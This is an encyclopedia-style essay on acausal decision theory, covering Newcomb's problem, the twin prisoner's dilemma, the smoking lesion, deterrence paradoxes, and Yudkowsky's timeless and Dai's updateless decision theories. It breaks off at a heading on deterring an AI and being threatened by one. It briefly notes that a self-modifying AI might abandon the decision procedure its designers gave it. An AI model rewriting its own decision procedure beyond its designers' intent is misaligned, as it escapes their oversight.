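# Acausal decision theory and its role in AI safety debates

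## Decision problems with predictors, copies and threats, 1969 to 2009

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. Its rival schools agree about most choices but disagree about a small family of cases in which someone has already predicted what you will do, or a copy of you faces the same choice. In these cases, your choice is evidence about something it does not cause. According to acausal decision theories, an agent should weigh both what its choice causes and what the same reasoning leads copies, predictors and similar agents to do.

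Philosophers argued over these cases for decades as puzzles about rationality. In the 2000s, people who worried about advanced artificial intelligence took them up as a practical problem. Anyone who has a program's code can copy it or run it to see what it will do, so a machine might routinely encounter predictors and copies of itself. How it should choose in these cases bears on whether it would cooperate with other machines and whether it would give in to threats.

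### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box or both. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, yours included, has already predicted this one. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

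| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. If you take one box, your expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If you take both, you get a certain $1,000 plus a 1% chance of $1,000,000, for an expected payoff of $11,000. Taking one box therefore looks much better.

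But the being has already made its prediction, and the million is either in the box or not. If it is, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, taking both leaves you $1,000 better off, whatever the predictor's record. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people split about evenly over what it is, and philosophers still disagree about it.

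The calculation that favours taking one box follows evidential decision theory (EDT), in which the best act is the one that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had taken it. The argument for taking both boxes follows causal decision theory (CDT), in which the best act is the one whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Both theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities.

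EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A, S)

Here A is an act, S runs over the possible states of the world, and u(A, S) is how good it would be to do A in state S. P(S | A) is the conditional probability of the state given the act, so it reflects any correlation between them. P(A > S) is the probability that S would hold if you did A. Robert Stalnaker proposed using P(A > S) in a 1972 letter to his fellow philosopher David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *Causal Decision Theory*. In Newcomb's problem your choice cannot alter the contents of the box, so for both acts P(A > S) equals your probability of S. If q is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

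EDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected value of taking one box is p × $1,000,000, and that of taking both is $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. These are equal at p = 0.5005, so a follower of EDT takes both boxes when the accuracy is below 50.05% and one box when it is above. The threshold is close to 50% because $1,000 is small compared with $1,000,000.

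One-boxers mainly argue that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists agree, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have found it empty whatever he did, and he at least gets $1,000. Many causal decision theorists also concede that if you knew you would one day meet the predictor, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor would detect it and fill the opaque box. On this view, it is rational to acquire a disposition that it is irrational to act on, and the same conflict arises with promises and threats.

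Wolpert and Benford (2010) respond differently, arguing in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the two camps have misread each other because the story describes two incompatible games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how its prediction depends on your choice, and you then set the choice. In the two-boxer's game, the prediction has its own probability, and you choose independently of it. The games are incompatible because a prediction cannot track a choice that is independent of it. Each camp calculates correctly for its own game. I think this moves the disagreement more than it resolves it, because a person facing the boxes must still decide which game she is in, and decision theorists disagree about that.

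A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which your choice is evidence about something it does not cause, such as a prediction of that choice or the choice of a copy of you. It does not have to include the boxes or the being from Newcomb's problem.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you know that the other player is a copy of you, or someone whose thinking matches yours step for step. The payoffs might be as follows, with yours first.

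| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $5, $5 | $0, $10 |
| You defect | $10, $0 | $1, $1 |

Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis a year later, noticed that each player here faces a Newcomb problem in which the twin's choice plays the role of the sealed box. A follower of CDT reasons that she has no contact with her twin and that defecting earns her $5 more if the twin cooperates and $1 more if the twin defects. She therefore defects, as does her twin, and each gets $1. A follower of EDT reasons that if she cooperates, her twin has almost certainly cooperated too, so she expects about $5 from cooperating and about $1 from defecting.

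If your twin matches your choice with probability p, cooperating is worth 5p dollars and defecting is worth 10 − 9p, so EDT favours cooperation only when p exceeds about 71%. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem, which matters for anyone who wants to extend the result from exact copies to strangers who merely think along similar lines.

In his *Scientific American* column in 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperating without mentioning copies. He called the reasoning "superrational". Suppose that all the players are perfectly rational, that they all know this, and that they all face the same situation. If the problem has a rational answer, they will all find it, so one player cannot cooperate while another defects. The only possible outcomes are that everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Everyone prefers the first, so a superrational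 player cooperates.

A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of Hofstadter's argument. She agrees that rational players in identical positions choose alike, but she holds that they all defect. Symmetry rules out the mixed outcomes but doesn't determine which of the matching ones occurs. She rejects Hofstadter's last step because it treats a player as choosing between the two matching outcomes for everyone, when each player controls only their own move. Later acausal theories depend on whether a deliberating agent may think of her choice as Hofstadter does.

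### The smoking lesion

EDT gets you the million and gets twins to cooperate, but the standard argument against adopting it is a medical case. In the late 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a common cause might explain why smokers get more cancer. He was wrong, but suppose he had been right, and a lesion both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. If you enjoy smoking, should you smoke?

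Suppose that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, entirely because of the lesion, and that you would pay $1,000 for the pleasure of smoking and $1,000,000 to avoid cancer. Applied directly, EDT values smoking at $1,000 − $200,000, a loss of $199,000, and abstaining at a loss of $50,000, so it tells you to abstain. But abstaining doesn't change whether you have the lesion, so it doesn't protect you from cancer. You give up $1,000 worth of pleasure only to get good news. Lewis called EDT "an irrational policy of managing the news". The problem has exactly the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and here most people's intuitions agree with CDT.

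Defenders of EDT reply that the direct application is careless. If the lesion works by making you want to smoke, you can notice that urge, or "tickle", and it already gives you all the evidence about the lesion that your choice could. Among people with the same urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who refrain, so a follower of EDT may smoke. The philosopher Ellery Eells generalised the point in the early 1980s. He argued that any common cause of a rational person's choice must work through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows those, her act gives no further evidence of that cause.

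The tickle defence faces two objections. Paul Horwich and others objected that people may not know their own beliefs and desires, or how these turn into choices. Brian Skyrms raised the second by modelling deliberation as a process in time. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) lays out his argument. If you are undecided when you face the two boxes, your eventual act is still strong evidence about the opaque box, so you lean towards taking only that one. As you grow surer of what you will do, doing it gives you less evidence, and the extra $1,000 starts to outweigh that evidence, so you lean back towards taking both. Deliberation can settle at a point where you are nearly sure of taking one box and the two options tie, in which case EDT does not reach CDT's answer. Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds that the two theories then agree over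 a wider range of cases, and conflict only where the decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

If the argument that lets a follower of EDT smoke works, it also leads her to take both boxes and give up the million. A theory that recommends smoking, taking one box and cooperating with one's twin has to treat a predictor differently from a lesion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, later tried to supply one with timeless decision theory.

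### Promises and threats

A predictor can be as ordinary as a driver who can tell whether you are lying, or a hostile government with good spies. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver around will take him home for a large reward, which he can pay only when he gets there. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can see this and leaves him there for the night.

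Parfit says the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though the decision would do him a lot of good. A man who knows that he never acts against his own interest knows that he won't pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. It would have been better for him to be trustworthy. Parfit does not conclude that the self-interest theory refutes itself, since under the theory such a man should make himself trustworthy if he can. Under the same theory, keeping his word will be irrational when the time comes.

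Yudkowsky turned this into a test for decision theories. In his version, quoted in the LessWrong wiki's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, you are dying of thirst, you and the driver are both perfectly selfish, the driver is a psychologist who reads faces extremely well, and the fare is $100 from a cash machine in town. A follower of CDT dies in the desert. She foresees that she will refuse to pay once she is in town, because nothing she does there can return her to the desert, and the driver sees this in her face. Arbital's explanatory article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* adds that the driver only needs to read faces fairly well, provided that you would pay the fare for the improvement in your odds of survival.

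Unlike Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker problem makes trouble for EDT as well as CDT. By the time the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, she already knows that the driver rescued her. Paying gives her no further good news about that, so under EDT, as under CDT, she keeps her money, and a driver who foresees this leaves her behind. She would do better with a policy of paying, but she cannot recover that policy by calculating afresh at the cash machine.

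Threats pose the same problem, with harms in place of benefits. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It expects the threat to work if it intends to carry it out, and fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. It also knows that if the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from ruling the postwar world, but would kill many millions of innocent people and perhaps, through fallout, end the human race. Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. Intending to retaliate would very likely prevent a terrible wrong, and the wrong and the retaliation would cause similar amounts of harm, but there are conclusive moral reasons never to retaliate. He concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil.

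This sounds absurd because we usually judge an intention by the act it aims at. Kavka's explanation is that intentions can have effects of their own, apart from the act, when other people respond to them. A deterrent intention is an extreme case, because if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. He also concludes, more strangely, that a rational and good person cannot form the intention, since she sees decisive reasons against the act. To do right, she would first have to corrupt herself through re-education that leaves her vengeful enough to intend it. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, presents a case without the moral element. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink, the following afternoon, a toxin that will make you ill for a day. You need not drink it to keep the money. The puzzle is whether you can intend to drink it when you know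 this.

David Gauthier argued in a 1984 paper on deterrence that if it is rational to adopt an intention, because adopting it serves your ends best overall, then it is rational to act on it when the time comes. On this view, it is rational to drink the toxin and to retaliate. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sided with Kavka. He argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He found it sad, but not inconsistent, that the act you should perform might cause the one you shouldn't.

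This repeats the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, judges each act at the moment of acting by what it will cause, though he allows that it may be beneficial to become someone who acts otherwise. Gauthier judges the act by the plan it belongs to, and later acausal theories are much closer to his view. But his position has the ugly implication that carrying out a useless massacre is rational, and Gauthier himself seems to have been uneasy about this. According to MacIntosh (2022), his 1984 theory covered both promises and threats, while a revised version of 1994 covered only promises. Promises differ from threats in that the hitchhiker who pays is still better off than if he had never promised, whereas a defender who retaliates after a failed threat suffers the attack and then further losses from retaliating.

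In practice people avoid the problem by precommitment, binding themselves in advance to an act they would not want to carry out when the time comes. Kavka mentions machines programmed to retaliate automatically, and handing control to people known to be vengeful. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour held that Gauthier's calculations make sense only where precommitments guarantee that the threat will be carried out. Lewis would add that no paradox remains with a machine in charge, because nobody has a later decision to make. He also saw no paradox in actual nuclear deterrence, and called the supposed one "completely bogus". Kavka, too, expected few real cases, since bluffing usually has a decent chance of working.

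Followers of CDT can justify precommitting if they do it before anyone has predicted their choice. Once the prediction has been made, committing can't change it, so they see no reason to do so. Precommitment therefore narrows the dispute to agents whose choices have already been predicted. Humans are rarely in that position, but it may be normal for a program whose code others hold.

### What "acausal" means

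The word "acausal" describes a dependence between two decisions that comes from shared reasoning or from prediction, with no signal or force passing from one to the other. A choice made today can therefore be linked to a prediction made yesterday without altering the past. Some philosophers have argued, however, that a perfect predictor would amount to a time machine. According to Wolpert and Benford, Nozick framed Newcomb's problem to exclude this possibility by requiring only that the predictions be highly accurate. In his words, the prediction will "almost certainly" be correct.

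Ordinary causes, running forward in time, explain the link. The way you think causes your choice, and it also caused the prediction, because the predictor studied you. Two copies of a program give the same answer to the same input because somebody copied the code. Your decision doesn't cause the prediction, and one copy's answer doesn't cause the other's. Everyone in the debate can accept these facts, but they disagree over whether the link gives you a reason to act.

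The strength of the link therefore depends on how similarly the other agent reasons to you, or how accurately it predicts you. If it neither reasons as you do nor has an accurate model of you, your choice is almost no evidence about what it will do, and EDT and CDT give the same advice. Anyone who argues that a distant or future mind is acausally tied to you must first show that it reasons like you or has an accurate model of you.

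Much of the later debate concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky works on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he helped found, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. In February 2009 he moved his essays from Overcoming Bias, a group blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson, to a new forum called LessWrong. Most acausal decision theory developed there, in posts and comment threads.

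## Timeless and updateless decision theory, 2006 to 2010

Because of the smoking lesion problem, one-boxers need a theory under which a predictor gives you a reason to act but a lesion does not. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, proposed an answer in *Good and Real* (2006). He argued that an agent in a deterministic universe can rationally act for the sake of something its act does not cause, if the right kind of link connects the two. He defended taking one box on this ground. Yudkowsky hoped to see an AI built, and he wanted a decision theory that it would have no reason to replace.

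Yudkowsky mentioned his solution, timeless decision theory (TDT), on LessWrong for a while before publishing any account of it. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, listed the main ideas after another contributor, Wei Dai, complained that people had wasted time guessing at them. In brief, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation is run or simulated. Yudkowsky (2010) argued for the theory in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a manuscript of more than a hundred pages.

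### A theory the agent would keep

One-boxers usually argue that taking one box makes more money. Yudkowsky asks instead what an agent would do if it could edit its own decision procedure. He calls a procedure reflectively inconsistent when an agent using it would prefer a different one, and he wanted a theory without this defect. In the words of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, "rational agents do not go around helplessly wishing they were less rational". CDT is reflectively inconsistent for a self-modifying AI that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow. If the AI adds code that makes it take one box, the predictor will foresee that and put the million in the box. CDT itself recommends this edit, because the edit causes the AI to get the million in the ordinary sense of "causes".

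The criterion needs a restriction, because somebody can always reward a bad way of thinking. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet, without considering the consequences. It reads your thoughts, so you cannot fake this. An agent that could rewrite itself to think alphabetically should do so, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical choice is rational. He therefore treats a problem as a fair test only if it is "decision-determined", meaning that the only thing about the agent that affects the outcome is what it decides at some point in the story. The alphabet case fails because the outcome also depends on how you think. Newcomb's problem passes because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will take only that box, whatever their reasons. Nozick's original version does not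 quite pass, because in a footnote he had the predictor leave the box empty for people who would decide by flipping a coin.

Yudkowsky uses this restriction to answer Gibbard and Harper, who had said that the predictor simply rewards irrationality. A predictor who rewarded a decision regardless of the reasoning behind it would not be biased against causal decision theorists, who could also get the million by deciding to take one box.

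James Joyce, a philosopher who defended CDT in a 1999 book, had a subtler reply. He imagines Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would rather be Irene's type. But she says that she envies Irene's options, with a million already in the account, and that she was right to take the money given her own. Yudkowsky answers that only the decision to refuse defines Irene's type, so Rachel is not envying an unrelated advantage such as good genes. He concedes that he has not shown CDT to be irrational. He claims only to have shown that a follower of CDT who cares about outcomes and expects to face such problems would want to replace it. Joyce can accept that and still say that taking the $1,000 is right. The weaker claim still matters to AI designers, because a machine that rewrites its decision procedure will stop following the one they gave it.

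Yudkowsky thinks the argument holds even when the predictor is far from perfect. He says CDT leaves out something that affects your payoff if other people can guess your decisions even 0.0001 better than chance. At that accuracy, taking both boxes is still the best choice in Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, but CDT gets the expected values slightly wrong. A slight error changes the answer when the choice is continuous, such as how much money to put into each of several projects.

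### A node for the output of a computation

TDT builds on causal diagrams in the form developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node is a variable, and arrows run from causes to effects. For example, rain makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Once you know that the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't help you predict how slippery it is, and statisticians say that the wetness "screens off" the rain. To find out what an intervention would do, you cut every arrow into the node you want to change, set its new value and trace the effects along the remaining arrows. Pouring water on the pavement makes it slippery but has no effect on whether it rained.

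Yudkowsky argues that ordinary causal diagrams leave something out, using the example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both machines down to the last transistor, but you have not done the multiplication. A reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each a probability of 50%. In an ordinary diagram, full knowledge of both machines makes their displays independent, so you should expect them to disagree half the time, even though anyone would in practice expect them to agree.

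Both calculators' displays depend on the product of 678 and 987, which you don't know. No signal passes between the calculators, and you haven't overlooked any physical fact that connects them. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about what a known computation will output, not a physical influence on the calculators. This uncertainty behaves in the diagram just as uncertainty about a common cause would.

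He then treats the agent's own decision in the same way. A decision procedure applied to a particular situation is also a computation with a fixed output, which the agent does not know until she has finished deliberating. An agent who follows TDT makes a decision in four steps:

1. She draws the diagram with a node C for the output of her decision computation, and an arrow from C to everything that runs the computation or predicts its result.
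2. She takes as given whatever she knows about her own starting state, because her genes and upbringing help to settle which computation she is.
3. For each act A open to her, she sets C to A and follows the effects downstream.
4. She performs the act with the highest expected value.

The formula is the one for CDT with a single change.

TDT: T(A) = Σ P((C = A) > S) × u(A, S)

The agent uses the probability that S would hold if her computation output A, instead of the probability that S would hold if she performed A. If nobody else runs or predicts the computation, it affects the world only through her own act, and the two theories recommend the same act.

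### The twin, the predictor and the gene

According to the paper's abstract, TDT yields mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but Yudkowsky never works through the case in the text. A diagram of the twin version has arrows from C to your act and to your twin's act, and the two acts together determine the payoffs. Each of you gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing.

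A follower of CDT cuts the arrow into her own act. Her choice then doesn't change the probability she assigns to her twin cooperating, so she defects. A follower of TDT leaves that arrow in place and sets C instead. If C is "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she gets $5, and if C is "defect", both defect and she gets $1, so she cooperates.

Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. Causal decision theorists had objected that Hofstadter's player reasons as if she chose for everyone, when she controls only her own move. Under TDT, the player evaluates her choice as if it settled both moves, because the same computation produces both and can have only one output. Yudkowsky argues that causal decision theorists are mistaken because, when they calculate the gain from defecting against a cooperating twin, they imagine the same program returning different answers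 to the same question, which they can see is impossible.

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the experimenters predict Andy's choice by copying him. Andy is an uploaded person, a mind that runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy him, run the copy through the experiment, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. At 8 a.m. Andy himself chooses. In the diagram, one arrow runs from C to the copy's choice and on to the contents of the box, and another runs from C to Andy's own choice. If Andy sets C to "one box", the copy also takes one box, so Andy gets $1,000,000. If he sets C to "both boxes", he gets $1,000.

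Yudkowsky adds a test of which diagram predicts better. Suppose the predictor filled the opaque box in 63 of the past 100 games. A causal decision theorist who is still undecided and regards his choice as independent of the prediction might give the box a 63% chance of being full. If he is then offered a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full, he will calculate that the bet gains him $215 on average. But he will lose the $100, because the predictor leaves the box empty for people who take both. He can avoid the loss by predicting his own decision first and then revising his estimate, but an agent who uses Andy's diagram does not need this extra step.

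A predictor does not need to run an exact copy. Yudkowsky points out that a quick method can give the same answer as a slow one, as when the schoolboy Gauss added the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. He models a reliable but imperfect predictor by drawing an arrow from C to the prediction and attaching a probability of error. The same device covers a twin who is only similar to you, with the same threshold of about 71% for cooperating. He calls the device "somewhat ad-hoc", but almost any real application of the theory would depend on it, because the copies would be imperfect.

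The paper's counterpart to the smoking lesion is Solomon's problem, named after a version in which King Solomon covets another man's wife. In Yudkowsky's version, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than those who don't, but only because a gene called CGTA makes people both chew gum and develop abscesses. Chewing gum itself protects against abscesses.

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
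|---|---|---|
| Have the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Don't have the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Under EDT, applied directly, you should avoid gum, just as you should not smoke. Under TDT, you should chew it. The gene is not downstream of C, so setting C to "chew" doesn't change your chance of having the gene, and it lowers your chance of an abscess in both rows. TDT thus treats a predictor differently from a lesion, because a prediction depends on the output of your decision computation, while a gene may influence which computation you run but does not depend on its output.

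The problem needs a contrived assumption to work, because if everyone had read the research and reasoned well, everyone would chew gum, and chewing would no longer be evidence of having the gene. Yudkowsky therefore supposes that people without the gene are naive evidential reasoners who avoid gum, while carriers run some other procedure that leads them to chew. A carrier who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining that her own decision changes while the other carriers' decisions stay the same. But all carriers run the same procedure, so if it led her to avoid gum, they would all avoid it, and avoiding gum would no longer be evidence of lacking the gene.

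He also offers a test that does not depend on diagrams. Before the predictor makes its prediction, a causal decision theorist would bind himself to take one box, but he would see no point in binding himself to avoid gum. So the two problems differ even by the causal theorist's own standards. Evidential decision theorists have the reverse difficulty in a case called Newcomb's Soda. You will drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One gives you an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and a prize of $1,000,000, and the other gives you a craving for vanilla and no prize. You then choose between the two ice creams, and choosing vanilla pays $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who picked each flavour had drunk the matching soda. At the moment of choice, EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. Before the soda, when a commitment is no evidence about which one you will get,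 it values them at $500,000 and $501,000. A follower of EDT would therefore bind herself to vanilla in advance and regret it when the time came to choose.

Yudkowsky tried Newcomb's problem and the soda problem on four friends who had not seen either problem before. Three took one box, and all three chose vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. He admits that the sample is tiny, but it illustrates his point that people who take one box don't necessarily follow EDT.

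### Wei Dai's updateless theory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, had meanwhile given up waiting for Yudkowsky to publish. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) combined ideas from the forum with some of his own to form what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The theory does not use causal diagrams.

Dai asks you to put yourself in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all your memories and sensory data. You must return an output, Y. If S returns Y when given X, then every program that calls S, or a logically equivalent routine, with that input also receives Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. To choose Y, you work out how the programs you care about would run under each possible output, then return the output with the best overall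 results.

A copy and a predictor need no special treatment in this scheme. Your twin's universe calls S twice with the same input, so both calls return the same answer. A predictor's calculation is a routine whose result depends logically on yours. If you don't know which program describes your universe, you keep a list of candidates, E₁, E₂ and so on stand for the ways they might run, and you choose the Y that maximises

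Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

Here P_Y is the probability of a set of histories supposing S returns Y, and U is how much you value that set.

Dai's theory is updateless because its agent always keeps its original probabilities. Ordinarily, an agent that observes something discards the possibilities it rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent can still use evidence, as he shows with an urn that contains five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the agent must state the probability that it will be red, and a standard scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best answer is 5/10 for the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second. An agent that updates gets these numbers by revising its beliefs. Dai's agent uses the observation only to identify which input it is responding to. It gets 4/9 by finding the answer to the input "one red ball so far"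 that would score best across all the possible orders of drawing, weighted by their original probabilities.

The 2009 version of UDT chose an output only for the input that had arrived, which falls short when copies of an agent need to act differently. Suppose that two copies of you are labeled 1 and 2, and that both win $10 if they press different buttons. Each copy should press the button the other does not, but neither can work out which button that is. They need to choose a whole rule, such as "press the left button if your label is 1 and the right if it is 2". In February 2010 Dai posted a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, in which the agent chooses the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up the output for its own input. An agent using this later form of UDT follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

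### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, is the case that most clearly separates UDT from TDT. Omega, the forum's stock name for a predictor that is never wrong and never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for the $100.

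If you pay, you lose $100 and get nothing in return. There is no further round, and Omega has already decided what it would have done on heads. You refuse under both CDT and EDT. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying gives you an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, so it is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. A policy of refusing is worth nothing. Dai wrote the case as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and heads and tails are swapped. The agent ends with an average of $5,050 if it pays and $100 if it refuses, again a difference of $4,950. Dai's agent pays because it still gives half the weight to the branch where the coin fell the other way.

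Omega does not have to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability p, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × p × $10,000 − $50 and the policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000. Paying is better whenever p exceeds 50.5%.

A follower of TDT does not pay, but she does pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case. The driver's judgement of her depends on C. If she supposes that C is "refuse", she must also suppose that the driver left her in the desert, so paying looks better even when she is already at the cash machine. The coin, however, does not depend on C. She takes tails as a known fact, and given tails, paying loses $100. Yudkowsky knew that the theory was incomplete in places, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* remarks that Nesov and Dai "may have solved one such problem" with the updateless approach. The table shows each theory's advice, with EDT applied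 without the tickle defence.

| | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Solomon's problem | chew gum | avoid gum | chew gum | chew gum |
| Hitchhiker at the cash machine | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay |

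The argument for paying is again the argument from self-modification. An AI that expected to meet Omega would rewrite itself to pay, whatever decision theory it started with. An AI that already follows UDT would pay without rewriting itself, even if it had no warning of the meeting. Gauthier held that you should carry out a plan if it was rational to adopt it, but only if the plan had actually been adopted. An updateless agent also carries out plans it never made, if it would have made them given the chance.

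The obvious objection is that someone who pays Omega after tails never receives the $10,000. She would have received it only if the coin had landed heads. By contrast, the one-boxer in Newcomb's problem leaves with a million dollars, and the hitchhiker who pays survives. Dai's formalism assumes that the objection is mistaken rather than answering it. It defines the agent's preferences over how the program runs on heads and on tails together, so a gain on heads counts in the agent's favour even after tails. Someone who cares only about the branch she is in can therefore follow the calculation and still refuse to pay the $100.

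### What nobody could yet say

Both theories require an agent to suppose that a fixed computation has a different output from its real one. For example, the product of 678 and 987 is 669,186, but suppose it were 669,168. The two calculators would show a different number, but it is unclear whether 987 times 678 would change as well, or whether adding up 987 copies of 678 would still give the old answer. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so logic alone doesn't determine which other facts should change along with the product. Philosophers and computer scientists now call this the problem of logical counterfactuals. An agent whose decision procedure returns "one box" faces the same problem when it works out what would follow if the procedure returned "both boxes".

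Yudkowsky admits that an agent following TDT, like a causal decision theorist, imagines impossible worlds, since only one of her options is the output her computation really has. He treats this difficulty as central to decision theory. He defends TDT on the grounds that the agent does not yet know which option that is, whereas a causal decision theorist imagines a world he can already see is impossible, in which one computation gives two results. This defence works only while the agent does not know what she will choose. If she proved in advance that she would take one box, she would know that taking both was impossible, and would have no obvious way to compare the two options.

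He also concedes that no experiment can settle the matter. Whichever act an agent performs, the result matches what her theory predicted for that act, and the theories differ only over what would have happened if she had acted differently. He claims a partial advantage for TDT: if you follow it and try the other option once, out of curiosity, you get what it predicted. A causal decision theorist answers that the proper test is for an outside force, unknown to the predictor, to push the button for you. You would then be $1,000 worse off with one box than with both.

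Neither Yudkowsky nor Dai had a method for working out which other computations depend on an agent's own. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the missing parts, including how to handle computations that are only uncertainly correlated with each other and computations that reason about others without simulating them. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky adds that causal diagrams are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematical proofs. Dai assigned the whole task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he did not specify, and called handling such uncertainty an open problem. The standard examples obscure this problem because they stipulate an exact copy or a reliable predictor. The theories describe how to use a logical connection between two strangers, or between a person and a machine, but provide no way to find out whether one exists. Functional decision theory, the later published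 successor of TDT, has the same problem.

A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a game in which you submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against AIs that run TDT. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player nothing. Suppose you submit a program that runs CDT, and each AI thinks it equally likely to face your program or another AI of its own kind. An AI expects 2.5 if it cooperates but only 1 if it defects, because the others of its kind would defect too. So it cooperates, your program defects, and you get 6. If you had submitted a TDT program, everyone would have cooperated and you would have got 5. Even someone who follows TDT would therefore submit a CDT program.

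A reply in the same thread argued that the example lies outside the class of problems TDT was built for, because the AIs in it respond to how your decision depends on theirs, not just to the decision itself. It also suggested that the AIs could resolve to defect against anyone who submits a CDT program, even if this left them worse off, so that nobody has a reason to submit one. But you might foresee that resolution and submit the CDT program anyway, expecting the AIs to see that you will not change your decision and to give in. Each side wants the other to treat its policy as fixed, and the reply compared this contest to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. With no communication and no order of play, neither theory determined who "acts first".

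## Deterring an AI and being threatened by one, 2007 to 2010

Before Yudkowsky or Dai had published a decision theory, people on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology, were discussing whether humans could threaten a machine that did not exist yet. Rolf Nelson, a contributor, proposed a way to do it in 2007. In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that such a machine might threaten humans.

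### Nelson's promise

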